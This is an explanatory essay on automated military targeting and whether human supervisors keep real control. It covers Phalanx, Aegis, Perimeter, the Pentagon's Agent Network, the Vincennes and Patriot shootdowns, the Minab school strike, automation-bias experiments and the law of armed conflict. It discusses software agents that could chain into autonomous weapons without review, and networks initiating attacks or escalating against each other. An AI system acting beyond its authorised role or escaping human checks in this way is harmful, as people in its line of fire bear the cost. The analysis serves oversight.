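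An error in February 1991 showed that limiting what a weapon may target does not protect everything in its line of fire. Iraq had fired missiles at a group of allied ships, and the American battleship *Missouri* released chaff, strips of reflective material that confuse radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, the *Jarrett*, locked onto the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit the *Missouri* but killed no one. The crew had put the gun in automatic mode to defend against missiles. It correctly detected an object in the air, but no one had chosen to fire at that object or toward the battleship beyond it.

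Aegis, the system that coordinates the radars and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers, lets a crew divide initiation between people and the computer more finely. Officers write rules in advance, based on features such as a track's speed, height, direction and identity. For each kind of track, they can have the computer prepare an engagement and wait for a person to fire, or they can choose a mode called auto-special, in which the ship fires unless someone stops it. A captain expecting sea-skimming missiles from one direction could reserve automatic fire for fast, low tracks from there and keep everything else under direct control. Much like the colonel's order, these rules delegate by area and target type, but the officers who set them are aboard the ship and can change them within moments.

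### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter so that it could still retaliate if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. The system went on duty in 1985. Most public knowledge of it comes from former officers and engineers interviewed after the Cold War, and they disagree about who would have initiated the launch.

Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command systems, described three conditions for Perimeter to transfer launch authority. The leadership had to activate the system in a crisis, sensors had to detect the light, radiation and ground shock of nuclear explosions, and communication with the General Staff had to fail. Authority then passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets that would fly across the country transmitting firing orders to the surviving missiles. If this account is correct, the network raised the alert and transferred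 authority, while people initiated the retaliation.

Other former officials described a system that could launch by itself. Yarynich said that planners had considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. Both accounts relied on memories of a system that officials had good reason to keep secret, though Yarynich's is more detailed. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still in service. No outsider is known to have inspected it, and its current settings are not public.

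Perimeter expands what people or machines may do when contact fails, the opposite of the safest rule for the gun at the eastern approach. Its defenders argue that this makes war less likely, because leaders who are sure of retaliation can wait to see whether a warning is real. The argument has some force, but it depends on the sensors distinguishing an accident or a smaller attack from the destruction of the government when nobody is left to correct an error.

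### The 2026 targeting doctrine

Those weapons all have a narrow purpose, but the revised American targeting doctrine of April 2026 covers how the whole joint force chooses what to attack. Bloomberg saw the document, which is unclassified but unpublished. According to the story carried by NDTV, the passage about AI initiating actions under human monitoring is in a new chapter on the future. The document adds that the speed of war and progress by adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

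The quoted passages do not specify which actions AI would initiate. Software already starts searches and raises alerts while a person monitors it, but letting it release weapons would be a large change for most of the force, though Phalanx and Aegis have long been able to do so. The doctrine's reference to completely autonomous systems suggests that it is meant to cover more than alerts, but "may require" describes a possibility and does not authorize units to field anything.

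The document also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It says AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that require clear ethical guidelines, but it does not supply those guidelines. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting says that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tools they use.

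The Pentagon replied that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That reply describes current practice, while the disputed passage is about the future, so both can be true. The Joint Staff said the changes came from a multiyear process that drew on exercises and war games. Until the military publishes the text, outsiders cannot check whether it distinguishes a target nomination from a launch.

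Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that they hoped more automation would prevent errors. For example, the network's software could compare a proposed target with public maps and, if it found a mismatch, pause the attack for a person to review. A mistaken pause can be dangerous if troops need help quickly, but it would only delay most planned attacks, so a commander can reasonably give software more freedom to stop an attack than to start one.

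### Software agents that propose targets

On June 25, 2026, the same day as Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for managing battles and choosing targets. An agent is software that carries out a multi-step task for a user. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. Both the announcement and the reply to Bloomberg say the network does not autonomously select or strike targets.

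The agents would therefore collect data, raise alerts and nominate targets, which are three of the five acts. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will include predictive targeting and that people will have supervisory roles. But if an agent shows a commander three options from 10,000 detected objects, the commander chooses the target from that list without having seen most of the 9,997 objects the agent excluded. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn argued at a congressional hearing in September 2026 that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control.

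Agents also make it easier to connect parts without anyone reviewing the whole. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* cites a Pentagon intelligence security official, who does not work on Agent Network, on the many opportunities for people in the department to build their own agents. The official said that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. If one unit's agent nominates vehicles and another unit's agent sends approved nominations to a launcher, then a third agent that approves routine entries to save time would complete an autonomous weapon, even though its author might think of it as an office tool.

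A simple safeguard is to deny agents the credentials that a launcher accepts, so that only a person can send it an order. This would keep a programmer from accidentally removing the person from the process, though it would not improve the nominations.

### The argument from speed

The main reason for letting networks initiate attacks is that people may be too slow. The argument has four premises:

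1. Attacks arrive faster than people can decide how to respond.
2. A network can decide in time.
3. The network's errors are tolerable.
4. Delay costs more than error.

If all four are true for a particular kind of target, a commander has a good reason to let the network fire first. They are easiest to defend for missiles attacking a ship. A missile flying five metres above the waves comes over the horizon about 28 kilometres from a radar mounted 20 metres up. At 300 metres per second, it arrives in just over 90 seconds, and at 800 metres per second in about 35. It covers the last two kilometres, where the Phalanx gun engages it, in about seven seconds at the lower speed and two and a half at the higher. There might be time for a 20-second veto when a slow missile appears on the horizon, but not once it is within the gun's range.

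The first premise is weaker for slower weapons. An attack drone flying at 50 metres per second takes five minutes to cover 15 kilometres, so the officer at the power station has time to approve a shot at one drone. If forty arrived together, she would have 7.5 seconds to decide on each. The problem would then be the number of drones, and more officers or a rule for the clearest cases might solve it without leaving every shot to the network.

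People on foot are slower still, though a gunfight can start without warning. In 2004 Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Military Times reports that the congressional commission opened its September hearing with this case. It shows that a person can sometimes judge such an encounter correctly in very little time, though one incident cannot show how often soldiers do.

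It also shows what is wrong with the second premise when the targets are people. Radar can measure a missile's speed, height and course, which are most of the facts that matter. A sensor network in Kirkuk could quickly and correctly have established that two men were firing a machine gun near American troops, but firing on them would still have been a mistake. A faster computer would have reached the wrong answer sooner unless its sensors and software could also recognise panic and a wedding.

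Whether the third premise holds depends heavily on how many harmless people or objects are present. Suppose software recognises 95 percent of hostile targets and mistakes 2 percent of harmless ones for hostile. At sea in wartime, ten missiles and ten friendly aircraft approach a ship. The software fires on 9.5 missiles and 0.2 aircraft on average, so about 98 percent of its targets are missiles. On a road used by ten fighters and 990 civilians, the same software fires on 9.5 fighters and 19.8 civilians on average, so only about 32 percent of its targets are fighters.

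The fourth premise compares two costs. Let p be the probability that a target the software calls hostile really is hostile. D is the extra loss caused by waiting if it is, and E is the loss from attacking if it is not. If waiting would let a person correct every error, the network should fire at once only when:

p × D > (1 − p) × E

For the missiles, p is 0.98. If waiting would lead to 50 deaths and a mistaken shot would kill a crew of two, the left side is about 49 and the right side is 0.04. On the road, p is 0.32. If each mistaken shot kills one person, firing immediately is better only if waiting would lead to more than two deaths per fighter. That would rarely happen, since soldiers can often take cover, block the road or watch for longer. The formula treats all lives as interchangeable, which a commander may have no legal or moral right to do, but it shows how much the two cases differ.

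D includes only the loss from waiting. People who defend automatic fire sometimes use the loss from the whole attack instead, which overstates the harm from delay. But people do not correct every error, and if the officer would catch only half the mistakes, the benefit of waiting for her falls by half. An American crew using Aegis shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, so the network has to be compared with the people who would actually be there.

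Even against missiles, whether a ship should use an automatic mode depends on where it is. If the same ship, with the same error rates, were beside an air route in peacetime, 1,000 airliners might pass for every missile. Only about 5 percent of the objects the software classified as hostile would then be missiles, and each airliner shot down could mean hundreds of deaths. A captain who was right to use an automatic mode during an attack in open water could be badly wrong to leave it on in a busy strait.

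The argument does not apply to preplanned attacks on buildings. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab. At least 168 people died, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school stood beside a naval base and had its own website. American investigators said US forces had probably carried out the strike, but by mid-September the Pentagon had not released its findings, and nobody had publicly established whether AI had helped select the target. Whatever the cause, buildings do not move, so planners can often spend another hour checking a target with little disadvantage.

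Yet targeting software is designed for speed against fixed targets too. Lyngaas reports that Michael Kurilla, who formerly led US Central Command, told an audience in April 2026 that the command had built a system able to attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a post by his successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI could turn hours or even days of work into seconds. Saving hours on preparation can leave more time for each decision, but only if commanders don't use that time for more targets.

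### When two automated systems react to each other

The four premises cover one side's system, but an enemy's network may respond to what that system does. Suppose two countries patrol a shared border with drones. When country A's software detects drones from B, it sends 1.5 times as many. B's software sends 0.9 times as many as it detects from A, which its engineers might reasonably consider calming. Each full exchange therefore multiplies the number of drones by 1.35, an increase of 35 percent. If each reply takes 30 seconds, two of B's drones become about 40 in ten minutes, after ten exchanges in which both networks have only moved sensors.

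If A's ratio were 1.1, the product would be 0.99 and the exchange would slowly die out. B's engineers cannot tell from their own software whether it will, because that depends on a setting in A's. Something similar happened harmlessly on Amazon in 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other. One set its price for a biology textbook just below its rival's, the other set its price about 27 percent above, and the price rose to more than $23 million before anyone intervened.

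Two hostile armies have no common operator that could pause both their networks, as an exchange can pause trading. In May 2010, as automated trading helped drive American share prices down within minutes, an exchange's software paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds. All the traders used that exchange and had to obey the pause, and prices soon began to recover. Each army could limit its own network, for instance by capping the number of drones it may send in an hour without an officer's approval, but a country that expects an attack will worry that the cap gives its enemy an advantage.

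Escalation becomes more dangerous as networks receive authority over later steps, such as firing. If country A's drones may also fire when country B's radar locks onto them, and B's radar locks on automatically when drones come close, two rules that each looked defensive can lead to a shot. Systems that can only shoot down incoming missiles carry less of this risk, because they do not strike the other side's territory. They may also give leaders time, since a country whose defences work has less need to retaliate at once.

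In September 1983, a Soviet satellite network reported five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought an attack with so few missiles was unlikely and reported a false alarm. The sensors had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. The network had authority to raise an alert, but people had to decide how to respond. If the network had been able to start a retaliatory strike, and an American network had been set to respond to that launch, the false alarm could have started a war before anyone questioned it.

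## Whether a supervisor can exercise authority in the time available

DARPA wanted many more people to do the kind of job Petrov had, watching a network and deciding whether its reports were accurate. In the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2002), the agency requested $60 million for research on embedded computers in fiscal 2003. One aim was to "promote the human role from that of operator to supervisor", which would also reduce the number of people a mission needed.

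The research included software for large groups of tiny robots. An operator would give tasks to the whole group instead of steering each robot, and in 2001 DARPA had tested software that coordinated ten or more robots on one job. Someone supervising ten robots may learn of a wrong turn only if the display shows it, whereas someone steering a single robot notices at once. An army that adopts such systems to reduce staffing will also be tempted to give each supervisor more to watch.

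### Four conditions for supervision

A supervisor has real authority over a machine's action only if she could recognise a mistake and prevent it. She needs:

- Relevant information: facts that could show the machine is wrong, and not only the label it has produced.
- Time: long enough to examine those facts before the action becomes irreversible.
- Competence: knowledge of the situation and of the mistakes the machine tends to make.
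- Power to stop the action: a control that works, and superiors who will accept its use.

A supervisor needs time, information and the power to refuse, and a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. An officer whose screen shows only the word "hostile" can only guess, even with an hour to spare and a working stop button. Incentives matter too, because an officer who expects punishment for every delay but none for approving a bad target has little reason to use her formal power to refuse.

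### How many alerts one person can check

The earlier network of a thousand nodes raised about 1,449 alerts a day at its middle threshold, or about 60 an hour, and only nine a day were true. Suppose a supervisor needs 90 seconds to check each alert, so she can check at most 40 an hour. If she skipped the remaining third at random, she would skip about three of the nine true alerts each day.

Even 40 alerts an hour is too many in practice, because alerts arrive in bunches. The table models the supervisor's workload with the same simple kind of queue used earlier for radio messages. It assumes that alerts arrive at random and that checks take 90 seconds on average.

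| Alerts an hour | Share of the hour spent checking | Average time until she has checked an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 30 | 75% | 6 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 15 minutes |
| 39 | 97.5% | 1 hour |
| 60 | 150% | Grows all night; 160 alerts wait after eight hours |

If the network must wait for the supervisor's approval before acting, these delays hold up the action. If it acts after a 20-second countdown unless she cancels, almost every action goes ahead unchecked, because a check takes 90 seconds even when nothing else is waiting. Adding a second supervisor to the same queue would cut the average delay at 60 alerts an hour to about three and a half minutes, but the army would save fewer staff than it hoped.

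A supervisor can always review targets faster by checking each one less. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, an article calling for binding rules on AI weapons, that human operators in Gaza spent only seconds verifying targets. The best-known figure comes from +972 Magazine, which in 2024 quoted an Israeli intelligence officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli army disputed the magazine's account of how it used the targeting software. At 20 seconds each, one person can review 180 targets an hour but can realistically compare only one or two facts about each.

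### The hardest cases go to people who are out of practice

Software could handle the easy alerts and pass only the rest to a person. In 2001 the National Research Council warned that designers automate what is easy to automate, which is often the less critical part of a job, and leave people the more critical part. It also warned that automation tends to fail in complex or dangerous conditions, or when several things go wrong together. A person who has not been following the routine work then needs time to understand the situation, and may not have it.

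A supervisor who can check 40 alerts an hour could judge 320 over an eight-hour watch. Most would be simple, and from them she would learn what a gust of wind or a stray cow looks like on her screen. If software settles 98 percent of the alerts, she sees only about six, all of them difficult for the software to settle. This solves her workload problem, but she loses the practice that made her good at the job.

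In a similar case from medicine, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced AI for other examinations, and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall. It still suggests that experienced people can lose some skill within months.

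The committee also described how poor automation had affected pilots of highly automated airliners. They had become confused about which mode the aircraft was in, or found that the automation added to their work in an emergency, when they had least attention to spare. Investigators then tended to blame the pilot.

### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead a person to miss something because the machine did not flag it, or to follow a wrong recommendation.

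In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people perform when a computer aid makes mistakes. They gave 80 students a simplified flying task with several gauges to watch. Half also had a computer that announced events and was usually right. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students with only the gauges. When the computer made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, about 65 percent of responses followed the computer.

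The students with the computer had the same gauges as the others, so they did not lack information. They had stopped looking at it.

*Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) used a task closer to the sensor-to-shooter link, in which participants matched enemy units with friendly ones that could attack them. Correct automated advice made them faster. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when the software had usually been right before, and more when it recommended a choice than when it only organised the information. A very low error rate, which a commander might reasonably want, makes people less prepared for the errors that remain.

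Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, briefly showed more than 500 people images and asked them to tell enemies from civilians in a simulated drone strike. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants had not been told the robot was reliable, but when it disagreed, they reversed their decision about two-thirds of the time and became much less accurate as a result.

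Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from a person or an AI, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Brief familiarisation courses could therefore make soldiers worse supervisors until they receive further training.

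These experiments used students and members of the public, who faced no danger and had no career at stake, but professionals can also be misled by automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced classified about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Experience helped a great deal, but the most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from about 82 percent to about 46 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

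There is less evidence from real operations for military targeting software. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported figures from 2024 in which Maven was right about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. The software has changed since, but an analyst who deferred to a tool with those scores would have become less accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians, which increased. This does not show that the software caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in 2017, the year the Pentagon started Maven.

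### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Navy investigators later compared recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system with what the crew had reported. The system had measured the aircraft climbing, but crew members had told the captain, William Rogers, that it was descending towards them and speeding up.

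An operator had also reported a military identification signal, although the airliner was transmitting a civilian one. The investigators thought the operator had probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, which both airliners and Iranian fighters used. Once the crew expected a fighter, later reports fitted that expectation, but one officer told the captain that the aircraft might be an airliner.

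Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. During that time his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and one of its guns jammed. He also knew the danger of waiting, since a year earlier two Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the frigate Stark, whose crew never fired at the missiles.

Rogers had the power to stop the engagement, and the system held the correct altitude. But the large display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing. To find out, a crew member had to read the altitude on a smaller screen, remember it and compare it with the next reading, in a room full of people talking over headsets. According to a later explanation, Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number, and the old number had gone to another aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have read accurate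 data for that aircraft instead of the airliner.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery also lacked a working link to the wider network, which might have provided another assessment of the aircraft. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system. Had they waited, the inquiry found, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

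Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. A headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers to readiness, apparently as preparation. The battery was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired as soon as they were ready. The person who gave the order did not stop the launch because they did not realise the order would cause it.

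John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns for the Army and returned to them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Testers had known for years that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this had not changed how crews worked. The Army had turned operators into supervisors but still trained them by drilling the right sequence of actions. Supervisors had to judge when the system might be wrong, which takes much longer to learn. Hawley concluded that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

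The Patriot software's error rate may have been very low. Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles in the same campaign, while coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties past dozens of Patriot units. A Pentagon advisory board pointed out that these flights gave the system millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Crews could work for weeks without seeing such an error, which is one reason they were not ready for it.

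### What Petrov knew

In September 1983, the Soviet officer Petrov distrusted a satellite warning of a missile launch, although the computer rated its reliability as the highest possible. He had reasons beyond the small number of missiles reported. He was an engineer who knew the satellite system well and knew that it had gone into service with faults. Operators watching the satellite's pictures could not see a launch, and ground radars, which would detect a real missile only some minutes later, never confirmed one.

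Petrov later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was false were about 50–50, and that his colleagues, who were career soldiers without his technical background, might have reported an attack. Most of what is known about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave many years afterwards.

Petrov had a reason to doubt one particular warning, based on his knowledge of the system and on other evidence, so his example should not be taken as a general rule. The Vincennes crew would have seen that the aircraft was climbing if they had trusted their sensors more, while the Tornado might have landed if the Patriot crew had trusted theirs less. A general order to trust the machine, or to distrust it, would have helped in one of these cases and caused a disaster in the other.

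### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The school's building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), satellite images show that a wall had separated the building from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. Later images showed painted walls and a sports field.

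Sources disagree slightly on the number of deaths. In April, Crootof (2026) gave a figure of at least 175 in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. Iranian officials first announced 168, and the Minab prosecutor later lowered this to 156, including 120 students, 26 teachers and a fetus. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths, had identified at least 157 people by name as of October 8, including 123 children. Its count is the best documented because its researchers looked for independent confirmation of each name. Sources also disagree on whether two or three missiles hit the site.

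In March The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported the preliminary finding that the Defense Intelligence Agency had passed the school to Central Command labelled as a military target. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises a later Bloomberg investigation based on anonymous accounts from more than two dozen current and former officials. According to that investigation, some American analysts had noticed the changes to the site in 2019, but they recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database, which continued to list the site as an enemy facility. Targeting staff used a satellite picture that was seven years old.

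AI's role is much less certain. Officials cited by Bloomberg said that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. The same officials said the company afterwards added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

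Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives a different account. Its sources, who included former military leaders, said the compound was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, and that AI at that time mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. They said people would also have reviewed the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But the sources were inferring what happened in Minab from how the process normally works.

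The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. The wrong classification was years old, so Maven did not create it, but staff may have checked less because they thought the software was checking. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that nothing published establishes that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. No one has published the log that would show what Maven displayed, who looked at it and for how long. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI moved faulty intelligence into decisions at unprecedented speed and left less opportunity to verify it. That is plausible, but confirming it would require the same log.

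There were also few people who might have caught the mistake. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site, and no rule required such a review. ProPublica reported that Central Command had cut its team of ten such specialists to one before bringing a few back for the Iran campaign. If a specialist needs 30 minutes to compare one target with recent imagery and public maps, ten people working eight-hour days could review 1,000 targets, about the number struck on the first day, in just over six days. One person would need more than two months. These were largely preplanned targets, so the reviews could have started well before the war, and the planners mostly chose how much time to allow for them.

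The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief* reports that Admiral Cooper told Congress the investigation was complex because the school sat on an active cruise missile site. Nearby missiles would not explain why the database labelled a walled-off school as military. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Pentagon's own report was nearly complete by October, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The defence bills in both houses of Congress included provisions to force its release.

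### What an approval proves

Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones, Lyngaas reported. Witnesses before a congressional human rights commission that September questioned this assurance. Mysyshyn argued that an approval button does not demonstrate control because the person who makes the final decision may lack the information, the time or the ability to challenge what the software recommends, Military Times reports. These are three of the four conditions above, and no one can tell from a log that records only "approved" whether any of them held.

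Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that policymakers should look beyond how autonomous a system is and also ask whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Statistical software may give a very different answer after a small change in its input, which makes its mistakes hard for a supervisor to anticipate. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warned against blaming AI for everything, because people set the rules it works within. If a commander has already accepted a certain level of civilian harm, even an attentive supervisor will approve strikes that cause it.

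The witnesses offered arguments and examples but no measurements of how often supervisors fail. Feldstein himself asked whether the Pentagon was collecting the data needed to find out.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to limit how many alerts reach one person. With 90-second checks, a cap of 20 an hour would keep the average wait at about three minutes. Someone still has to decide what happens to the other 40 alerts. Raising the detection threshold hides some real intruders along with the false alarms. For preplanned targets, an easier remedy is to have somebody check each target before anyone attacks it, so the checking rate sets the pace of the bombing. A commander who wants 1,000 strikes in a day would have to provide enough reviewers or accept fewer strikes.

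A second review of a target helps only if it is independent of the first. Suppose five of every 100 proposed targets are wrong and a reviewer catches half of them. A second reviewer of equal skill who worked from fresh imagery would leave about one wrong target in 100, but one who consulted the same database as the first would probably repeat the same mistakes and leave two or three. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* treats the absence of cross-checking as a central failure in that strike. It also says that targeting software can already flag old data and prompt further verification if someone configures it to.

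Displaying uncertainty can help a supervisor decide which alerts deserve her 90 seconds. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this in 2006 with 30 instructor pilots and a simulated aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Pilots who could see the aid's changing confidence were better at rejecting its wrong advice and stalled less often. But a confidence figure reflects only the uncertainty that the software can measure. In Minab, a program could have reported 99 percent confidence that it had found the building listed in the database, even though the database was wrong. A reviewer would have learned more from seeing the date of the last image beside the label.

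Planted errors make up for the rarity of real ones. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Airports respond by inserting pictures of fake weapons into screeners' X-ray images. An army could similarly insert false target labels for supervisors to catch. If a supervisor caught 150 of 200 planted errors over several months, her commander could directly estimate how effective her checking was.

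In an experiment with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that people who had experienced failures of an automated aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis. Training with planted errors also needs a technical barrier that prevents fake targets from reaching a launcher. Drawing on research on aircraft automation, the National Research Council said that training should not be used to fix a bad design. The Vincennes crew needed to be calmer, but they had an equal need for a display that showed whether an aircraft was climbing.

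Outsiders could use records of refusals to see whether supervision changes anything. If 5 percent of proposed targets are wrong and a supervisor catches half of those, she should refuse about five in every 200. The chance that she would refuse none of the 200 is less than 1 percent. A long run without refusals suggests either that the software is much better than its testers found or that she has stopped checking, but outsiders can't tell which from the number alone. If her superiors set a target for refusals, she may start refusing correct proposals to meet it. The records become useful when someone compares them with errors planted to test her and with what investigators later find at the attacked sites.

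Witnesses at the hearing proposed related steps. Feldstein called for reviews after operations to check whether AI-assisted systems had identified their targets correctly. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International wanted the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties to include any AI involvement, which the law does not specifically require. Mysyshyn wanted tests under realistic time pressure that also check whether operators can interrupt the system. Such tests would have exposed the problem with the Patriot battery's automatic mode.

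### When software catches the person's mistake

Some defenders of automation accept all the evidence on automation bias but still favor automation, because people make terrible mistakes without AI. Crootof recalls an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians after the military misidentified them. If software on the Vincennes had announced "this aircraft is climbing", it could have contradicted the crew while there was still time. Some targeting experts hope for automatic comparison with public maps, which might have flagged the school in Minab.

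The reply is strongest for software that questions a person's decision, because a warning may save a school, and checking a false one only takes some time. The reply also fits Feldstein's point that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. Whether the software works depends on what people do once they have it.

Suppose a target list contains 100 errors and human reviewers catch 60 of them, leaving 40. Software that independently caught half the errors would leave the reviewers 50 to find. If they stayed as careful as before, 20 would get through. But if they came to rely on the software and caught only a fifth of what it missed, 40 would get through, as many as without it. Officials told Bloomberg that some of the staff preparing the strikes on Iran already believed they had a tool that would flag outdated intelligence.

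## Rules on human judgment and responsibility for harm

An officer who plans an attack has a legal duty to verify the target, even if she believes software has already done so. The duty comes from the law of armed conflict, which applies to people and states rather than machines. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined the treaty but accepts its basic rules on attacks as customary law, which binds every state.

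### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may attack only fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A farmhouse can become a military objective when a mortar crew moves in, and normally stops being one when the crew leaves. The law also protects fighters who are wounded or surrendering.

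Under the rule of proportionality, attackers must not go ahead if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage they anticipate. The law sets no fixed ratio between the two. Whether an attack is lawful depends on what the attackers could reasonably have expected, not on the result. If a shell kills a family that nobody could reasonably have known about, the attack may still have been lawful. If planners expected to kill 50 civilians to destroy one empty truck, the attack was unlawful even if the shell missed.

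The rules on precautions require everyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and warn civilians when circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practical in the circumstances at the time.

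The duty to cancel an attack is hard to meet with a weapon that acts alone. A spotter who sees children near a target can call the gun crew. The gun at the eastern approach has no spotter, so its own sensors would have to detect the children, or a person with a working link would have to be watching. Otherwise the colonel can comply only by setting limits so narrow that children are unlikely to come near a target.

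### How a network that only reports affects compliance

Even a network that only supplies information, and attacks no one, determines much of what planners know. Suppose a display shows a farmhouse as empty, based on a drone's report from 40 minutes ago. If people arrive at random times, on average once every two hours, there is about a 28 percent chance that someone has arrived since the report. An officer who doesn't know the report's age cannot account for this when she estimates civilian harm.

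If a drone could check the house again in two minutes, a second look is probably feasible, and the commander would find it hard to justify skipping it. If the enemy is jamming the drone and shelling her troops from the house, she may lawfully act on the old report. Because good sensors make more checks practical, an army that has them can be required to check more than an army without them.

A display can also omit legally relevant facts. VigilNet's display left out a person standing beside a vehicle, so an officer relying on it could underestimate the civilian harm and fire in good faith. The engineers who designed the display knew what it left out, but they may have designed it years earlier and would not normally count as planners of the attack.

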